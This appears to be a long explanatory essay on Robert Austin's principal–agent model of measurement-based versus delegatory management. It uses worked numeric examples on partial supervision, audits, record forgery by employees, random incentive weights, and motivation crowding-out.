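An agent who cares more than the one in the original example may not need a bonus either. If the weight is above 1.25, the ninth and tenth units are worth more to the agent than the effort they take. The agent then works all ten units at (5, 5) on a flat wage, and a bonus on interviewing can only worsen the split. In this example, a bonus on one activity can improve the work only if the weight is between 0.625 and 1.25. The exact limits depend on the invented numbers, but the reasoning holds without them. Below the range, a bonus large enough to increase effort distorts the work too much, and above it the agent has no more effort to give.

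At a weight of zero, Austin's agent becomes Holmström and Milgrom's contractor, and any bonus on interviewing makes the work worthless.

### Paying for the measures

If measuring were free, the principal in the original example would choose full supervision. The work would be worth 10 instead of 8, and the agent would need 0.5 in extra pay, so the principal would be 1.5 better off than with no supervision.

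The gain from the 7/12 bonus is smaller. The value rises by 1.6, to 9.6. Subtracting 2.5 for the extra effort leaves the agent with 7.1, compared with 8 when unsupervised, so the agent needs 0.9 more in pay. The bonus comes to about 3.7, but the principal can lower the flat wage to offset the excess. The principal therefore gains 0.7. The principal has to pay the agent more than under full supervision for work that is worth less, because a motivated agent dislikes seeing the job done in the wrong proportions.

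Measuring costs money, though, and measuring interviews may cost much more or much less than measuring a search for openings. The table shows the gains of 1.5 and 0.7 after subtracting three invented pairs of costs. The gain without supervision is zero in every case.

| Cost of measuring interviewing | Cost of measuring the search for openings | Gain from full supervision | Gain from the 7/12 bonus | Best choice |
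|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | full supervision |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | partial supervision |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | −1.2 | −0.5 | no supervision |

Each arrangement is best in one of the three cases. Austin reaches the same conclusion in general terms in *Comparing Delegatory and Measurement-Based Management*, where the best investment in measurement can result in no, full or partial supervision, depending on the organisation, the task and the employees' internal motivation. In his view, measuring only part of a job can therefore be the right choice for a principal who knows that the measure is incomplete, knows how far the agent will shift effort toward what is measured, and sets the reward accordingly. The danger is that the principal mistakes partial supervision for full supervision and keeps raising the reward because the score keeps rising.

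The situation in the middle row of the table is probably common, because the activities that are easiest to count are often not the ones that matter most. Neely and Austin quote a senior operations manager who told one of them that "we measure everything that walks and moves, but nothing that matters." If measuring one activity costs 0.2 and measuring the other costs 1.5, an organisation can reasonably measure only the first, but it then has to keep the reward small.

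Austin and Larkey distinguish three obstacles to measuring a dimension of work, any one of which can defeat the attempt:

- **Measurability** is whether important aspects of the work can be reduced to a simple and reasonably compact number. Software quality is a notorious case. Organisations often count defects instead, which is at best a hint of whether the software suits the customer's purpose.
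- **Attributability** is whether the principal can connect the number to whatever caused it. When several people have worked on one product, it may be impossible to say who contributed what, even afterwards.
- **Evaluability** is whether the principal can tell if the number is good or bad. A distinctive piece of work may have no standard to compare it with, and comparing it with last time means little if the process has changed since.

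Spending more on measurement will not always overcome these obstacles. Austin and Larkey argue that they come from the whole work situation, including the manager's own knowledge, and not just from poorly chosen measures. A manager who can see everything a database designer does may still lack the expertise to judge it. In the model, this amounts to a cost so high that the principal cannot supervise fully.

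A cheap, rough measure of the neglected activity may not help much either. *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, by Robert D. Austin, takes the model to mean that the principal must measure every relevant aspect equally well, or the agent will neglect the badly measured ones. In a later formal model by Thiele, the principal pays for additional measures to get a better division of effort.

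The calculation also depends on the agent's internal motivation. With a weight of ½ instead of 1, the agent needs 1.5 in extra pay to accept a target of (5, 5), and the gain from full supervision drops from 1.5 to 0.5. Even the cheapest pair of measures in the table would use up all of that gain. Partial supervision would do worse, since no bonus on interviewing alone improves this agent's work. The principal might do better to spend the money on making the agent care more about the customer, which Austin calls delegation.

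## Does harm come only from measuring part of the job?

Austin's central claim is that rewarding only some of a job's critical dimensions makes the work worse, and that rewarding all of them avoids the problem. He is right that unintended reactions "become possible" whenever measures are imperfect. A page later he goes further, writing that dysfunction "seems destined to accompany organizational measurement" unless an organisation can perfect its measures or prevent certain uses of them. This stronger claim fails on a simple example, and the claim that rewarding every critical dimension avoids the problem needs assumptions that few workplaces meet.

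### Partial measurement without dysfunction

For the interviewer with at most ten units of effort, a moderate bonus on one activity distorted the work without causing dysfunction, while a large one caused both distortion and dysfunction. For some agents, no bonus causes dysfunction, however large. In another invented example, the value of the work is again 2√(ab), where a is interviewing and b is finding openings. This agent gives the customer's value a weight of 4 and subtracts (a + b)²/2 for the burden of effort. No hours are free of that burden, and effort has no upper limit. The burden of a little more effort, per unit, equals the total effort so far, so it rises smoothly.

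On a flat wage the agent divides effort evenly. Each unit of effort then adds 1 to the value of the work, which gives the agent a benefit of 4, so the agent stops when the disutility of another unit would be 4. That happens at (2, 2), where the value of the work is 4.

Now the principal offers a bonus of 6 for each unit of interviewing. The agent adds effort to each activity until a further unit costs as much as it brings in:

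- interviewing: 4√(b/a) + 6 = a + b
- finding openings: 4√(a/b) = a + b

The solution is (6.4, 1.6), where both sides equal 8. The agent now spends four times as much effort on interviewing as on finding openings, and less on finding openings than before. But the agent's total effort doubles, and the value rises from 4 to 6.4.

Any bonus on interviewing raises the value in this example. If q = √(a/b), the two conditions give a total effort of 4q and a value of 8q²/(1 + q²). A larger bonus increases q, so the value rises towards 8.

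| Bonus per unit of interviewing | Interviewing, finding openings | Value to the customer | Extra pay the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| 0.85 | (2.5, 2.0) | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | (6.4, 1.6) | 6.4 | 14.4 |
| 15 | (15.1, 0.9) | 7.5 | 105.9 |

The last column shows why a sensible principal would not offer the larger bonuses in this table. Apart from pay, the agent's satisfaction is 4 × 4 − 8 = 8 on a flat wage and 4 × 6.4 − 32 = −6.4 with the bonus of 6. The agent therefore needs at least 14.4 more in total pay, while the customer gets only 2.4 more in value. If the principal earns 1 for each unit of value, only bonuses below about 1.6 are worth offering. A bonus of 6 is a very bad deal for the principal, but it isn't dysfunction, because the customer is better off than with no measure.

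Whether a bonus on one part of a job does harm depends on how quickly the cost of further effort rises. In this example, another unit costs twice as much at eight units of effort as at four. If the cost of effort is (a + b)³/12 instead, another unit costs four times as much at eight units as at four, though an agent on a flat wage still chooses (2, 2). As the bonus grows, the value then peaks at about 4.6 and falls below 4 once the bonus passes about 12.4. A ceiling of ten units is the extreme case, since no bonus can raise effort above it. People have a limited number of hours, so most jobs are probably closer to the ceiling than to the smooth curve. A large enough bonus on one part of such a job will do harm, but a moderate one may not.

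### Full coverage with the wrong rates

Dysfunction can also occur when a principal measures every critical dimension perfectly but pays for them in the wrong proportions. Suppose the interviewer has ten units of effort, and the office pays 11/3 for each unit spent interviewing and 1 for each unit spent finding openings. The interviewer gains 8/3 by moving a unit from openings to interviewing, just as if the office paid 8/3 for interviewing and nothing for openings. The interviewer therefore spends nine units on interviewing and one on finding openings, and the work is worth 6, compared with 8 on a flat wage.

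Thiele expresses the size of such an error as the angle between two arrows. One arrow represents what a unit of effort on each task is worth to the firm, and the other represents how much it adds to the measure. If the arrows point the same way, the agent divides effort as the firm wants. If they don't, the firm's profit is lower, and it is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle. In the earlier example of tasks worth 3 and 1, the measure that counts them equally is 27 degrees off, and the one that reverses the weights is 53 degrees off.

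Choosing the right rates may also require information that only the agent has. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, consider an agent who finds one of two tasks easier and an employer who doesn't know which. The employer can measure performance on both tasks, with some random error. If the agent knows that both tasks pay the same rate, all the agent's effort goes into the easier one. To get effort on both, the employer would have to pay in proportion to how tiring the agent finds each task, for example 1.5 times as much for a task that is 1.5 times as tiring.

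Offering a choice of contracts does not solve this. An employer might offer one contract that pays more for task 1, hoping to attract people who find task 1 hard, and another that pays more for task 2. But the first contract is even more attractive to people who find task 1 easy, who would do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of openly stated linear contracts can get both types of agent to work on both tasks.

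Their agent has no internal motivation, so the result is starker than it would be for Austin's interviewer. The problem also disappears if the employer can see effort exactly, because the employer can then demand a fixed amount of each task.

### Unequal accuracy and false records

*Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, by Robert D. Austin, maintains that agents neglect a badly measured activity, but whether they do depends on what is wrong with the measure. Suppose the office pays the same interviewer 1 for each recorded unit of either activity, but its log misses half the effort that goes into finding openings. The interviewer in effect earns 1 for interviewing and only ½ for finding openings, and settles at about (6.2, 3.8), which is worth 9.7 instead of 10. The office can correct this by paying 2 for each recorded unit of effort on openings, if it knows how much the log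 misses.

Random error does harm less directly. If the log is sometimes too high and sometimes too low but right on average, another unit of effort still earns the same on average, so the agent has no reason to divide effort differently. But a cautious agent wants compensation for the risk, so the office can save money by lowering the rate on the noisy measure. Unless it also lowers the other rate, effort shifts towards the activity that is measured more accurately. An agent who has no internal motivation and finds both activities equally tiring would move all effort there, even for a slight difference in rates.

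False records are harder to correct for, because a good forgery looks like a record of real work. If the less motivated interviewer, who gives the customer's value a weight of ½, accepts a target of (5, 5) for 1.5 in extra pay, doing all the work honestly leaves them no better off than refusing. But if inventing a record takes half as much effort as doing the work it describes, the interviewer can put in only the eight units of effort that don't reduce their satisfaction, spending six on real work and two on inventing records of another four. This raises their satisfaction by 0.5.

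The records then show (5, 5) and the agent collects the extra pay, but the customer gets (3, 3), which is worth 6 instead of 8. The office has a measure for every critical dimension and the right target, yet the work is worse than it would be with no measures. An agent with a weight of 1 would do the work honestly, because cheating would take too much value from the customer. Internal motivation therefore also helps keep the measures accurate.

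People can also raise a figure without forging anything. The magazine *U.S. News* ranks American law schools by a published formula that covers reputation, selectivity, graduates' employment and faculty resources. Ederer and colleagues report that schools have cut full-time enrollment to raise their median admission-test scores. They also report that schools have created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure, although these jobs don't show that any outside employer wanted the graduates.

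### Is the claim true by definition?

Austin's assumptions exclude all of these problems. He assumes perfect measures, so records can't be forged and a log can't miss half the work. Someone must still decide what to reward, but Austin's principal already knows what the customer wants and picks the most profitable target.

Together, these assumptions make the second half of the claim nearly true by definition. If the principal knows the best mix, sees exactly how much effort goes into each part and pays only for that mix, then an agent who gets paid must have delivered it. The model can still show how much extra pay the agent needs under full supervision and whether the measures are worth their cost.

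With this definition, a defender of the claim can explain away any failure. The interviewers at Blau's employment office found ways round eight measures, but a defender could reply that the office had never had full supervision. If supervision instead counts as full whenever the reward depends on measures of every critical dimension, the claim can be tested, and the forged records and badly chosen rates show that it is sometimes wrong.

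The first half of the claim does not have this problem. Whether incomplete measurement does harm depends on how much effort people have to spare and how much they care about the customer, and an employer can learn something about both.

### Adding one more measure

Few employers can measure everything, so they often have to decide whether to add one more measure to an incomplete set. Suppose a job has three critical activities, a, b and c, and is worth 3∛(abc) to the customer. The agent supplies nine units of effort whatever the pay, so the job is worth at most 9, when the effort is split equally (3, 3, 3). The employer offers a bonus of 1.5 per unit on each activity it measures. The table compares an agent who gives the customer's value a weight of 1 with an agent like the contractor in Holmström and Milgrom, who doesn't care how the effort is divided and will follow the employer's wishes.

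| Activities that earn the bonus | Value with the motivated agent | Value with the indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 9 |
| one | 6.2 | 0 |
| two | 7.9 | 0 |
| all three | 9 | 9 |

With the motivated agent, the first measure leaves the employer worse off, and each later one recovers part of the loss. With two measures, the employer is still worse off than with none. With the indifferent agent, adding the second measure achieves nothing, because the third activity still gets no effort. The table is deliberately harsh, since a bonus cannot bring in extra effort here.

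In Thiele's model, more measurement always helps, because he assumes that any spending on it brings the measure closer to what the firm values. The gains diminish, and perfect alignment is prohibitively expensive, so the firm stops when a little more alignment is no longer worth its cost. A firm that starts with a worse measure spends more on improving it but still earns less profit. Part of the gain from better alignment goes to the agent, because the firm responds by offering a larger bonus and cannot charge the agent for the job.

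Thiele cites Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001), who found that a firm can reduce distortion by combining several measures appropriately. His formula shows how much the weights matter. If three tasks are equally valuable and the firm measures only the first two, with equal weight, it earns two thirds of the maximum profit. If it adds a measure of the third task with the same weight, it earns the maximum. But if the new measure has five times the weight of the others, profit is only 60 per cent of the maximum, which is worse than leaving the third task unmeasured. Profit also falls to 60 per cent if the firm instead adds a second measure of the first task and sums the scores.

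Adding an unhelpful measure can leave an employer worse off if its weights come from habit or a committee, whereas an employer who chooses the weights well can ignore the measure. Thiele describes Brickley and Zimmerman's (2001) study of a business school at the University of Rochester that changed how it evaluated and rewarded staff in the early 1990s. Teaching improved significantly, but research output fell. Whether this was progress depends on how much the school should have valued teaching relative to research.

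In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, a survey of ways to design measures, Manheim (2020) argues that even a rough measure of something neglected can be very useful. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education do not affect it. But each new measure gives people something new to game. Testing more subjects does not help if pupils can cheat on all the tests, and the extra tests take time away from lessons.

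### Audits

Austin's division into no, partial and full supervision leaves out employers who measure something only some of the time. In the earlier case, measuring the search for openings cost 1.5, too much for full supervision to be worthwhile. Checking the search at random one time in five would cost the office 0.3 on average. If the agent still delivers (5, 5), the office then gains 1.0, twice as much as from partial supervision.

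The agent gains 0.25 by meeting the interviewing target but cutting the search to 3.2 units, which saves 2.25 in effort and gives up 2 in satisfaction from serving the customer. If the office checks every time, the threat of losing the 0.5 in extra pay is enough to prevent this. If it checks one time in five, the agent would lose only 0.1 on average. At that rate the penalty would have to be at least 1.25, so the office would need to be able to cut the basic wage as well. Rarer audits need larger penalties, but an employer cannot take more than the law allows or the employee has.

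Austin leaves probabilistic measurement out of his main model and returns to it in his eighteenth chapter, on the implications for society. He argues there that his model weakens the idea, which he traces to Hobbes, that sanctions hold the social contract together, because much behaviour is too hard to observe and enforce. The penalty an audit requires also supports this conclusion, since it grows as the chance of detection falls.

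In *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies*, Sinclair-Desgagné (1999) proposed that the employer always measure the visible task and audit the less visible one only when performance on the visible task is high. This reverses the usual practice of investigating people whose figures look bad. At the employment office, a supervisor would check the interviewers with the highest counts, and those who had found no openings would lose money.

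Sinclair-Desgagné (2001), in *Incentives in Common Agency*, explains the mechanism for an agent who works for two principals. Working harder on the visible task brings more pay directly and also makes an appraisal of the less visible task more likely. The principals set the rewards so that the agent wants to be appraised, but an agent who has neglected the less visible task stands to lose from the appraisal. Effort on one task therefore makes effort on the other more worthwhile, so the agent has a reason to increase both.

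The scheme has two main conditions. First, the result on each task must depend only on the effort and luck that went into that task. Second, the agent's aversion to risk must fall fast enough as their wealth rises, or making the appraisal attractive would be too expensive. Formally, the agent's absolute prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty leads someone to save, must be more than three times their absolute risk aversion. Sinclair-Desgagné considers this plausible, but it is demanding. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics, does not meet it, because their prudence is only twice their risk aversion.

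Audits can also distort work. *Can Audits Backfire* examines public procurement in Chile, where officials had some choice between holding auctions and awarding contracts directly, and the audit rules treated the two methods differently. After an audit, officials shifted from auctions towards direct contracts, the opposite of what the regulations intended. Competition fell, and prices rose for a group of products where the shift was large and prices could be compared.

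### Criteria that nobody knows in advance

Partial measurement distorts work because agents know which part is measured. Bentham saw a way around this in 1830. He argued that civil service candidates would have to study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test.

Ederer and colleagues turn this idea into a contract. The employer announces two pay formulas and promises to choose between them at random. One pays β for each point on task 1 and kβ for each point on task 2, where k is less than 1, and the other swaps the two rates. An agent who works only on the easier task will be paid well or badly depending on the draw. A cautious agent can insure against this by dividing effort more evenly. As long as the agent works on both tasks, the difference in effort between the easier and the harder one is

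ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / (rβ(1 − k)),

where r is the agent's aversion to risk and λ is how many times as costly the harder task is.

If k is zero, only one task earns anything, and the difference in effort between the tasks is ln λ/(rβ). With λ = 1.5, β = 1 and r = 4, for example, the agent puts about 0.22 units of effort into the easier task and 0.12 into the harder one. Raising r to 8 halves the difference, and if r is 1, the agent ignores the harder task. So an employer who pays for only one of the two tasks, as under partial supervision, can still get effort on both, but only if the agent is cautious enough (that is, if r is high enough).

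The employer has to compensate that agent for the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open contract is better if the employer knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent isn't cautious enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer's need for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference for one task. Random weights are better when balance matters enough to the employer and at least one of three things is true:

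- The agent only slightly prefers one task.
- The agent is very cautious and the measures are accurate.
- The errors in the two measures are small or closely correlated.

Manheim describes practical problems that this model leaves out. Employees can work out a secret measure from who gets rewarded, so secrecy works best for a measure that the employer uses once and then replaces, as examiners do with questions. Employees also need to understand the goal, or the rewards will seem arbitrary. Choosing some of the criteria after the work is finished lets an employer discard a figure that someone has gamed, but it delays feedback and can look like favouritism. Random weights seem unfair too, and they won't match what each part of the work is worth. All of these methods can reduce employees' trust in their employer, and with it some of the goodwill that makes people work well on a flat wage.

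Manheim also suggests rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of for pushing a figure as high as possible. In the example with ten units of effort, a bonus that stops at 6.4 units of interviewing keeps the value at 9.6 however high the rate, whereas an unlimited bonus of 8/3 reduces it to 6. But the employer has to know where to set the limit, and people may treat it as a goal. In Manheim's example, airlines responded to a cap on crews' working hours by scheduling crews as close to the cap as they could, so some crews may have worked more than before.

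## Delegation as the alternative, and why partial measures persist

An employer who can't measure a whole job well can pay a bonus on part of it, leave workers alone, or make them care more about the result. Austin calls the last option delegatory management.

### Raising effort without a bonus

Under delegatory management, employees earn a flat wage and decide how to divide their effort. The manager relies on trust and a shared purpose to get them to do more. *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations, by Robert D. Austin* quotes Austin's advice that managers lead "by example and through persuasion" and by giving clear direction.

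Austin's unsupervised agent already divides effort as the customer would like but stops too soon, at (4, 4) in the example of interviewing and finding openings. Delegation is meant to increase effort without changing how it is divided. If good leadership or closer contact with jobseekers raised the agent's weight on the customer's value from 1 to more than 1.25, the agent would continue to (5, 5) for the same wage, and the work would be worth 10 instead of 8.

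The principal gains 2 from this, minus the cost of raising the weight. Delegation beats the best arrangement in the earlier table of measuring costs if it costs less than 1.0 when both activities are cheap to measure, less than 1.5 when only interviewing is, and less than 2.0 when neither is. More generally, Austin recommends comparing the profit from the best investment in measurement with the profit from the best investment in delegation, and choosing the more profitable one.

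*A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* criticizes Austin for having no compelling method for getting people to produce more without a bonus. In a chapter of *Business performance measurement* (Neely, 2002), Margit Osterloh and Bruno Frey of the University of Zurich offer more specific recommendations. They suggest that managers talk to employees, let them help set goals, make sure they see the results of their work, and use procedures that employees consider fair. These suggestions are sensible, but it is hard to predict how much extra effort any of them will bring, whereas an employer can at least calculate what a bonus will cost.

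Many professions already work roughly like this. An article in The American Interest (2013) points out that employers don't pay doctors, architects or professors by the piece, because they cannot measure the quality of such complex services. They rely instead on professional standards and people's pride in their work.

Austin and Jody Hoffer Gittell, in another chapter of the 2002 collection, describe an airline that did something similar with its managers. Gittell had studied how four airlines get planes to depart on time. Local managers at the airline with the best overall record on delays, lost bags and complaints could not say how headquarters assessed them. One answered "I don't know" and laughed. Headquarters followed the results, and an executive would call the next day to ask about a decision, but the managers did not fear these calls. Managers at other airlines worked under fixed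 quotas of delays and complained of harassment.

This suggests that delegation can include a good deal of oversight. But it is weak evidence that delegation caused the good results, because the airlines differed in other ways and headquarters may find it easier to trust managers whose planes leave on time.

*Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) models a manager who may waste an employee's work by overruling it, but may also contribute work that makes the employee's effort more useful. When the two work closely together, leaving the employee alone can also reduce motivation.

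### Employees who don't know the best mix, or don't care

Delegation works best when employees know what the customer needs. Suppose an interviewer believes that four fifths of the effort should go into interviewing. Eight units of effort are then split (6.4, 1.6), which is worth 6.4. A manager who inspires the interviewer to work ten units gets (8, 2), which is worth 8. Explaining the right split would also have raised the value to 8, without any extra effort.

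The recent graduate in the review on Nehrlich's blog is one such case. The problem is fairly easy to fix if someone in the organisation does know the best mix. *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* recommends that product managers tell every engineer what they know about customers, so that the engineers can divide their own time sensibly.

People who know what the customer wants but prefer to do something else are harder to deal with. Austin and Larkey describe a software developer at a start-up that was struggling to survive and had a client deadline to meet. The developer opposed software patents on principle and spent part of the time writing a program to generate random patent applications, apparently to frustrate the patent authorities. The client's work was finished on time, but the chief executive would have preferred the developer to put all of that effort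 into saving the company, though she thought there was little she could do about it. The developer was highly motivated, but Austin's model requires a motivation to do work that serves the customer.

Osterloh and Frey admit that internal motivation is harder to change than pay, and that its effects are less certain. An employer may do better by hiring people who already care. Austin and Larkey think this happens naturally in knowledge work, because people choose such professions for the work itself. But employers can't easily tell in an interview how much an applicant cares about customers, and a partial measure can make the selection worse, because a firm that pays generously for one measured activity may attract people who are good at raising the figure but not necessarily the best at the job.

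Austin assumed his agent's motives rather than establishing them from data, and researchers still disagree about what to assume. *Assumptions about Human Motivation have Consequences for Practice* (Gagné and Hewett, 2024) contrasts agency theory, in which people pursue their own interests and organisations must constrain them, with self-determination theory. Under self-determination theory, people do well when they have autonomy, and can adopt an organisation's goals as their own if it meets their psychological needs. Austin's agent combines the two. Whether delegation looks attractive or naive depends largely on how much real employees care about the customer, which cannot be determined from the model.

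### Which method costs less

Austin expects measurement to be cheaper when work is repetitive and well understood. A manager on an assembly line has thousands of chances to learn which steps matter and how to check them, while a manager of a research project has few. The assembly-line checks also remain useful because the work stays the same.

The cost of delegation depends more on relationships. Austin expects it to be lower where employees identify with the organisation, which they may do if they expect to stay for many years. He discusses Japanese companies that offered lifetime employment, drawing on William Ouchi's book *Theory Z*. A consultant who will leave in six months has less reason to adopt a client's purposes, and a contractor's staff have their own employer to please.

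Some work is badly suited to both measurement and delegation. In *When Neither Management Method Seems Recommended*, Austin's example is a firm that the US Department of Defense hires to build a missile guidance system more sophisticated than any before it. Because the work is new, it is hard to know what to measure. Delegation is also expensive, because the work crosses the boundary between two organisations and the principal is a government bureaucracy.

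A principal in this position can try to change the job by dividing the system into parts and writing a specification for each, which would make more of the work measurable. This might help with the routine components, but it is least likely to help with the new technology, where a specification written in advance may be wrong. The other possibility is to build a closer relationship with the contractor, which takes time and may conflict with public purchasing rules.

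These conditions are plausible, but Austin reached them by reasoning from costs and did not measure what delegation costs in a sample of organisations. They are more useful for deciding which method to consider first than for predicting which will work best.

### Does reward displace internal motivation?

Austin doubts that an employer can successfully combine the two methods by adding a bonus for workers who already care, because he thinks external reward often displaces internal motivation. Austin relied on work by Bruno Frey, Kenneth McGraw, and the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, according to passages from his book that the blogger Jagger has published.

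Displacement could turn a good bonus into a bad one. With a weight of 1, a bonus of 7/12 for each unit of interviewing led to ten units of effort and raised the value of the work from 8 to 9.6. If the bonus also halves the agent's weight on the customer's value, the agent supplies only eight units, split at about (6, 2), and the value falls to 6.9, even though the count of interviews still rises from 4 to 6. With a weight of ½, no bonus on interviewing alone can bring the value back up to 8.

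Full supervision would be affected less, because a target of (5, 5) still fixes the split. But the agent would need higher pay to accept it and would have more reason to forge the records.

Much of the evidence for displacement comes from laboratory experiments. Typically, students work on an interesting puzzle, some of them for pay, and the researchers then measure how long each student keeps playing during a break, when nobody is paid. Students who expected pay tend to lose interest sooner. Deci explained this by distinguishing two effects of a reward. It can reduce people's interest by making them feel controlled, so that they no longer see the activity as their own choice, but it can also increase their interest by showing them that they are doing well.

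Osterloh and Frey review four meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of many others:

| Meta-analysis | What it covered | Conclusion about displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Wiersma (1992) | 20 studies from 1971 to 1990 | supported |
| Tang and Hall (1995) | 50 studies from 1972 to 1992 | supported |
| Eisenberger and Cameron (1996) | studies from 1971 to 1991 | "largely a myth" |
| Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) | 68 experiments from 1971 to 1997 | supported for tangible rewards on interesting tasks |

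The 1999 analysis included all the studies that Eisenberger and Cameron had used, and several later ones. Osterloh and Frey conclude that the effect undoubtedly exists. Frey and Deci are not neutral, since Frey had brought the theory into economics and Deci was testing his own idea in the last of these analyses. But the larger set of studies does favour Osterloh and Frey's conclusion, and their claim is limited. The effect occurs only when people already find the task interesting and feel that the reward is controlling them. It is stronger for money than for symbolic rewards, and for expected rewards than for unexpected ones.

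It is less clear how much this matters at work. A puzzle experiment measures interest after the payments stop, but most employers keep paying. Enjoying a puzzle is also different from wanting to serve a customer, the motive that keeps Austin's agent on the best-mix path. Canice Prendergast, whom Austin and Gittell cite, argued in 1999 that conclusive evidence of displacement was sparse.

Osterloh and Frey cite some evidence from outside the laboratory. In a Swiss community, 50.8 per cent of people surveyed would accept a nuclear waste repository nearby, but only 24.8 per cent would when offered money. Among 116 managers at medium-sized Dutch firms, those whose superiors controlled them more closely worked fewer hours. Neither result is about a bonus for doing a job. They also cite a large company that fitted car windows, where productivity rose by 20 to 36 per cent after a switch from hourly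 wages to piece rates. If the piece rates displaced any internal motivation, their direct effect was much larger. Osterloh and Frey accept this, and recommend performance pay for simple jobs that are easy to measure.

Demanding targets don't always seem to displace motivation in complex work either. Austin and Larkey discuss Codman and Shurtleff, a division of Johnson & Johnson that used measurement intensively, but always in long discussions between managers and their staff. Only the person responsible for meeting a target had the right to change it, which Austin and Larkey suggest may have let people keep a sense of control. They also suggest that such systems may be dysfunctional in ways that have yet to appear. That is possible, but one could say the same of any successful system, so it is a poor reason to dismiss the case.

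### Measuring for information only

A manager who delegates can still use measurement, as long as it is informational rather than motivational. Austin divides informational measurement into two kinds. Coordination measurement helps with day-to-day decisions, as when a print shop counts its paper so it doesn't run out. Process refinement measurement helps an organisation find better ways of working.

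Frederick Taylor's studies of manual labour are Austin's example of process refinement. Taylor found that men loading coal and iron ore moved more in a day if they lifted less than they could each time. The studies began as a way to learn about the work, but managers then used them to control the loaders by giving strict orders about how much to lift.

Managers can later use a figure collected for planning to judge employees. Even if one manager honestly promises to use it only for planning, the next may not keep that promise. Employees therefore have reason to make their figures look good from the start, which makes the figures less useful for planning as well.

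One remedy is aggregation, or reporting figures only for a group. Suppose the office pays the large bonus of 8/3 on the average number of interviews held by ten interviewers. Each interviewer then earns only about 0.27 for one more unit of interviewing. Each chooses about (4.5, 3.5) instead of (9, 1), and the value of each interviewer's work is 7.9 instead of 6. Aggregation removes most of the distortion, but it also removes the incentive to work more than eight units.

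Austin and Gittell describe something close to aggregation at the best-performing airline. Airlines usually charge each late departure to the department that caused it, such as baggage or catering. At several airlines, this led to arguments over blame, and staff avoided helping with flights that looked likely to be late in case the delay went on their record. The best performer introduced a "team delay" for problems between departments, which became the category staff used most for delays within their control.

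The airline lost some detail about what had gone wrong, but employees became more willing to discuss it, so managers may have learned more overall. At another airline, a safety coordinator unofficially achieved the same thing by offering to take the blame for a delay, and colleagues who had been keeping their distance came to help.

Self-assessment goes further and leaves the figures with the people doing the work. Austin and Larkey compare it to a sprinter training with a stopwatch. Managers who don't see the figures can't use them to plan staffing or compare methods, but if they do see them, the arrangement may not last. One of Austin's interviewees described an organisation whose staff measured their own work, posted the graphs on a wall and used them to improve. A senior executive walked past, circled one group's numbers in red pen, wrote "great work" and signed it. The graphs came down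 the next day, and nobody put any up again.

The executive meant only to be kind, but the praise showed staff that someone important was judging them by the graphs. In *AoAD2 Practice*, a guide for software teams, Shore and Warden (2021) adopt Austin's term "delegatory management" and advise managers to make measurements inconsequential. They also say flatly that measurement-based management doesn't work, a stronger claim than Austin's model supports.

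### What the eight experts said

Austin interviewed eight specialists in software measurement, including Capers Jones, John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories and Daniel Paulish of Siemens, and asked them 26 open-ended questions. He chose software partly because interest in measurement was high there, and partly because his model implied that it was usually a poor place to control people by measurement, so he expected to find dysfunction.

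Almost all of the experts strongly agreed that the main reason to measure software development was to gain information rather than to motivate people, according to a passage that Jagger quotes. Austin adds that most approved of using measures to coordinate work and to run something like experiments on it. David Card believed that a research programme at his company had improved its understanding of how it produced software. Jones compared managers to doctors taking a patient's pulse and blood pressure, and called some of the advice managers received "measurement malpractice".

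But some experts also expected the same measurement system to motivate people, which Austin thought would lead to failure. In *Purely Informational Measurement*, he quotes E. O. Tilford's view that measurement would be tremendously successful if someone could separate it from motivation. Tilford added that he didn't know how to do it.

In a 1995 essay that Shore quotes in *Work in Progress*, Tom DeMarco wrote that he suspected the software industry had accidentally reinvented Management by Objectives, a system of managing people through agreed targets. He thought most people who used that system had known it was causing dysfunction.

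These interviews are evidence of what leading practitioners believed in the 1990s, including that one set of figures could safely serve both purposes. Eight people's opinions cannot show how often measurement does harm, and Austin himself writes that some of the experts disagreed with him. Osterloh and Frey therefore overstate the findings when they cite the interviews as showing that measuring performance is highly counterproductive in complex software work.

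### Why partial measures persist

Economists usually assume that people do what is best for them given what they know. Austin explains in *How Dysfunction Arises and Persists* that this assumption makes lasting dysfunction puzzling, because a principal who is worse off because of the measures should change them.

Austin's "earnest" explanation is that principals mean well but mistake partial supervision for full supervision. This is an easy mistake because the measured score and the value of the work may both rise at first. Suppose the employment office pays a bonus of 7/12 in the first quarter, 3/2 in the second and 8/3 in the third, and learns the value of each quarter's work three months after the quarter ends. At the start of the third quarter, the manager knows that the count of interviews has risen twice and that the value of the work rose from 8 to 9.6 in the first quarter. Raising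 the bonus again looks reasonable, but it lowers the value to 6.

Managers may also make disappointing results worse. Austin describes a "standardisation reflex", in which a principal redesigns the job to be more uniform and measurable, measures it, gets dysfunction again and repeats the process.

Austin doubts that principals who have been through this cycle several times are still making an honest mistake. His "cynical" explanation is that the measure serves them even if it harms the customer. Most principals are also agents who report to someone above them. If the manager of the employment office answers to a ministry that looks only at the number of interviews, the bonus of 8/3 is the best one in the example for the manager, since it produces the highest count. The ministry is then practising partial supervision on the manager, who passes the distortion down to the interviewers.

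The two explanations call for different remedies. Better information about the customer would help an earnest manager, but a cynical one would ignore it until someone changed what the manager was judged on. Austin suggests a culture in which people don't attribute results to individuals, so that nobody gains much from a good-looking figure.

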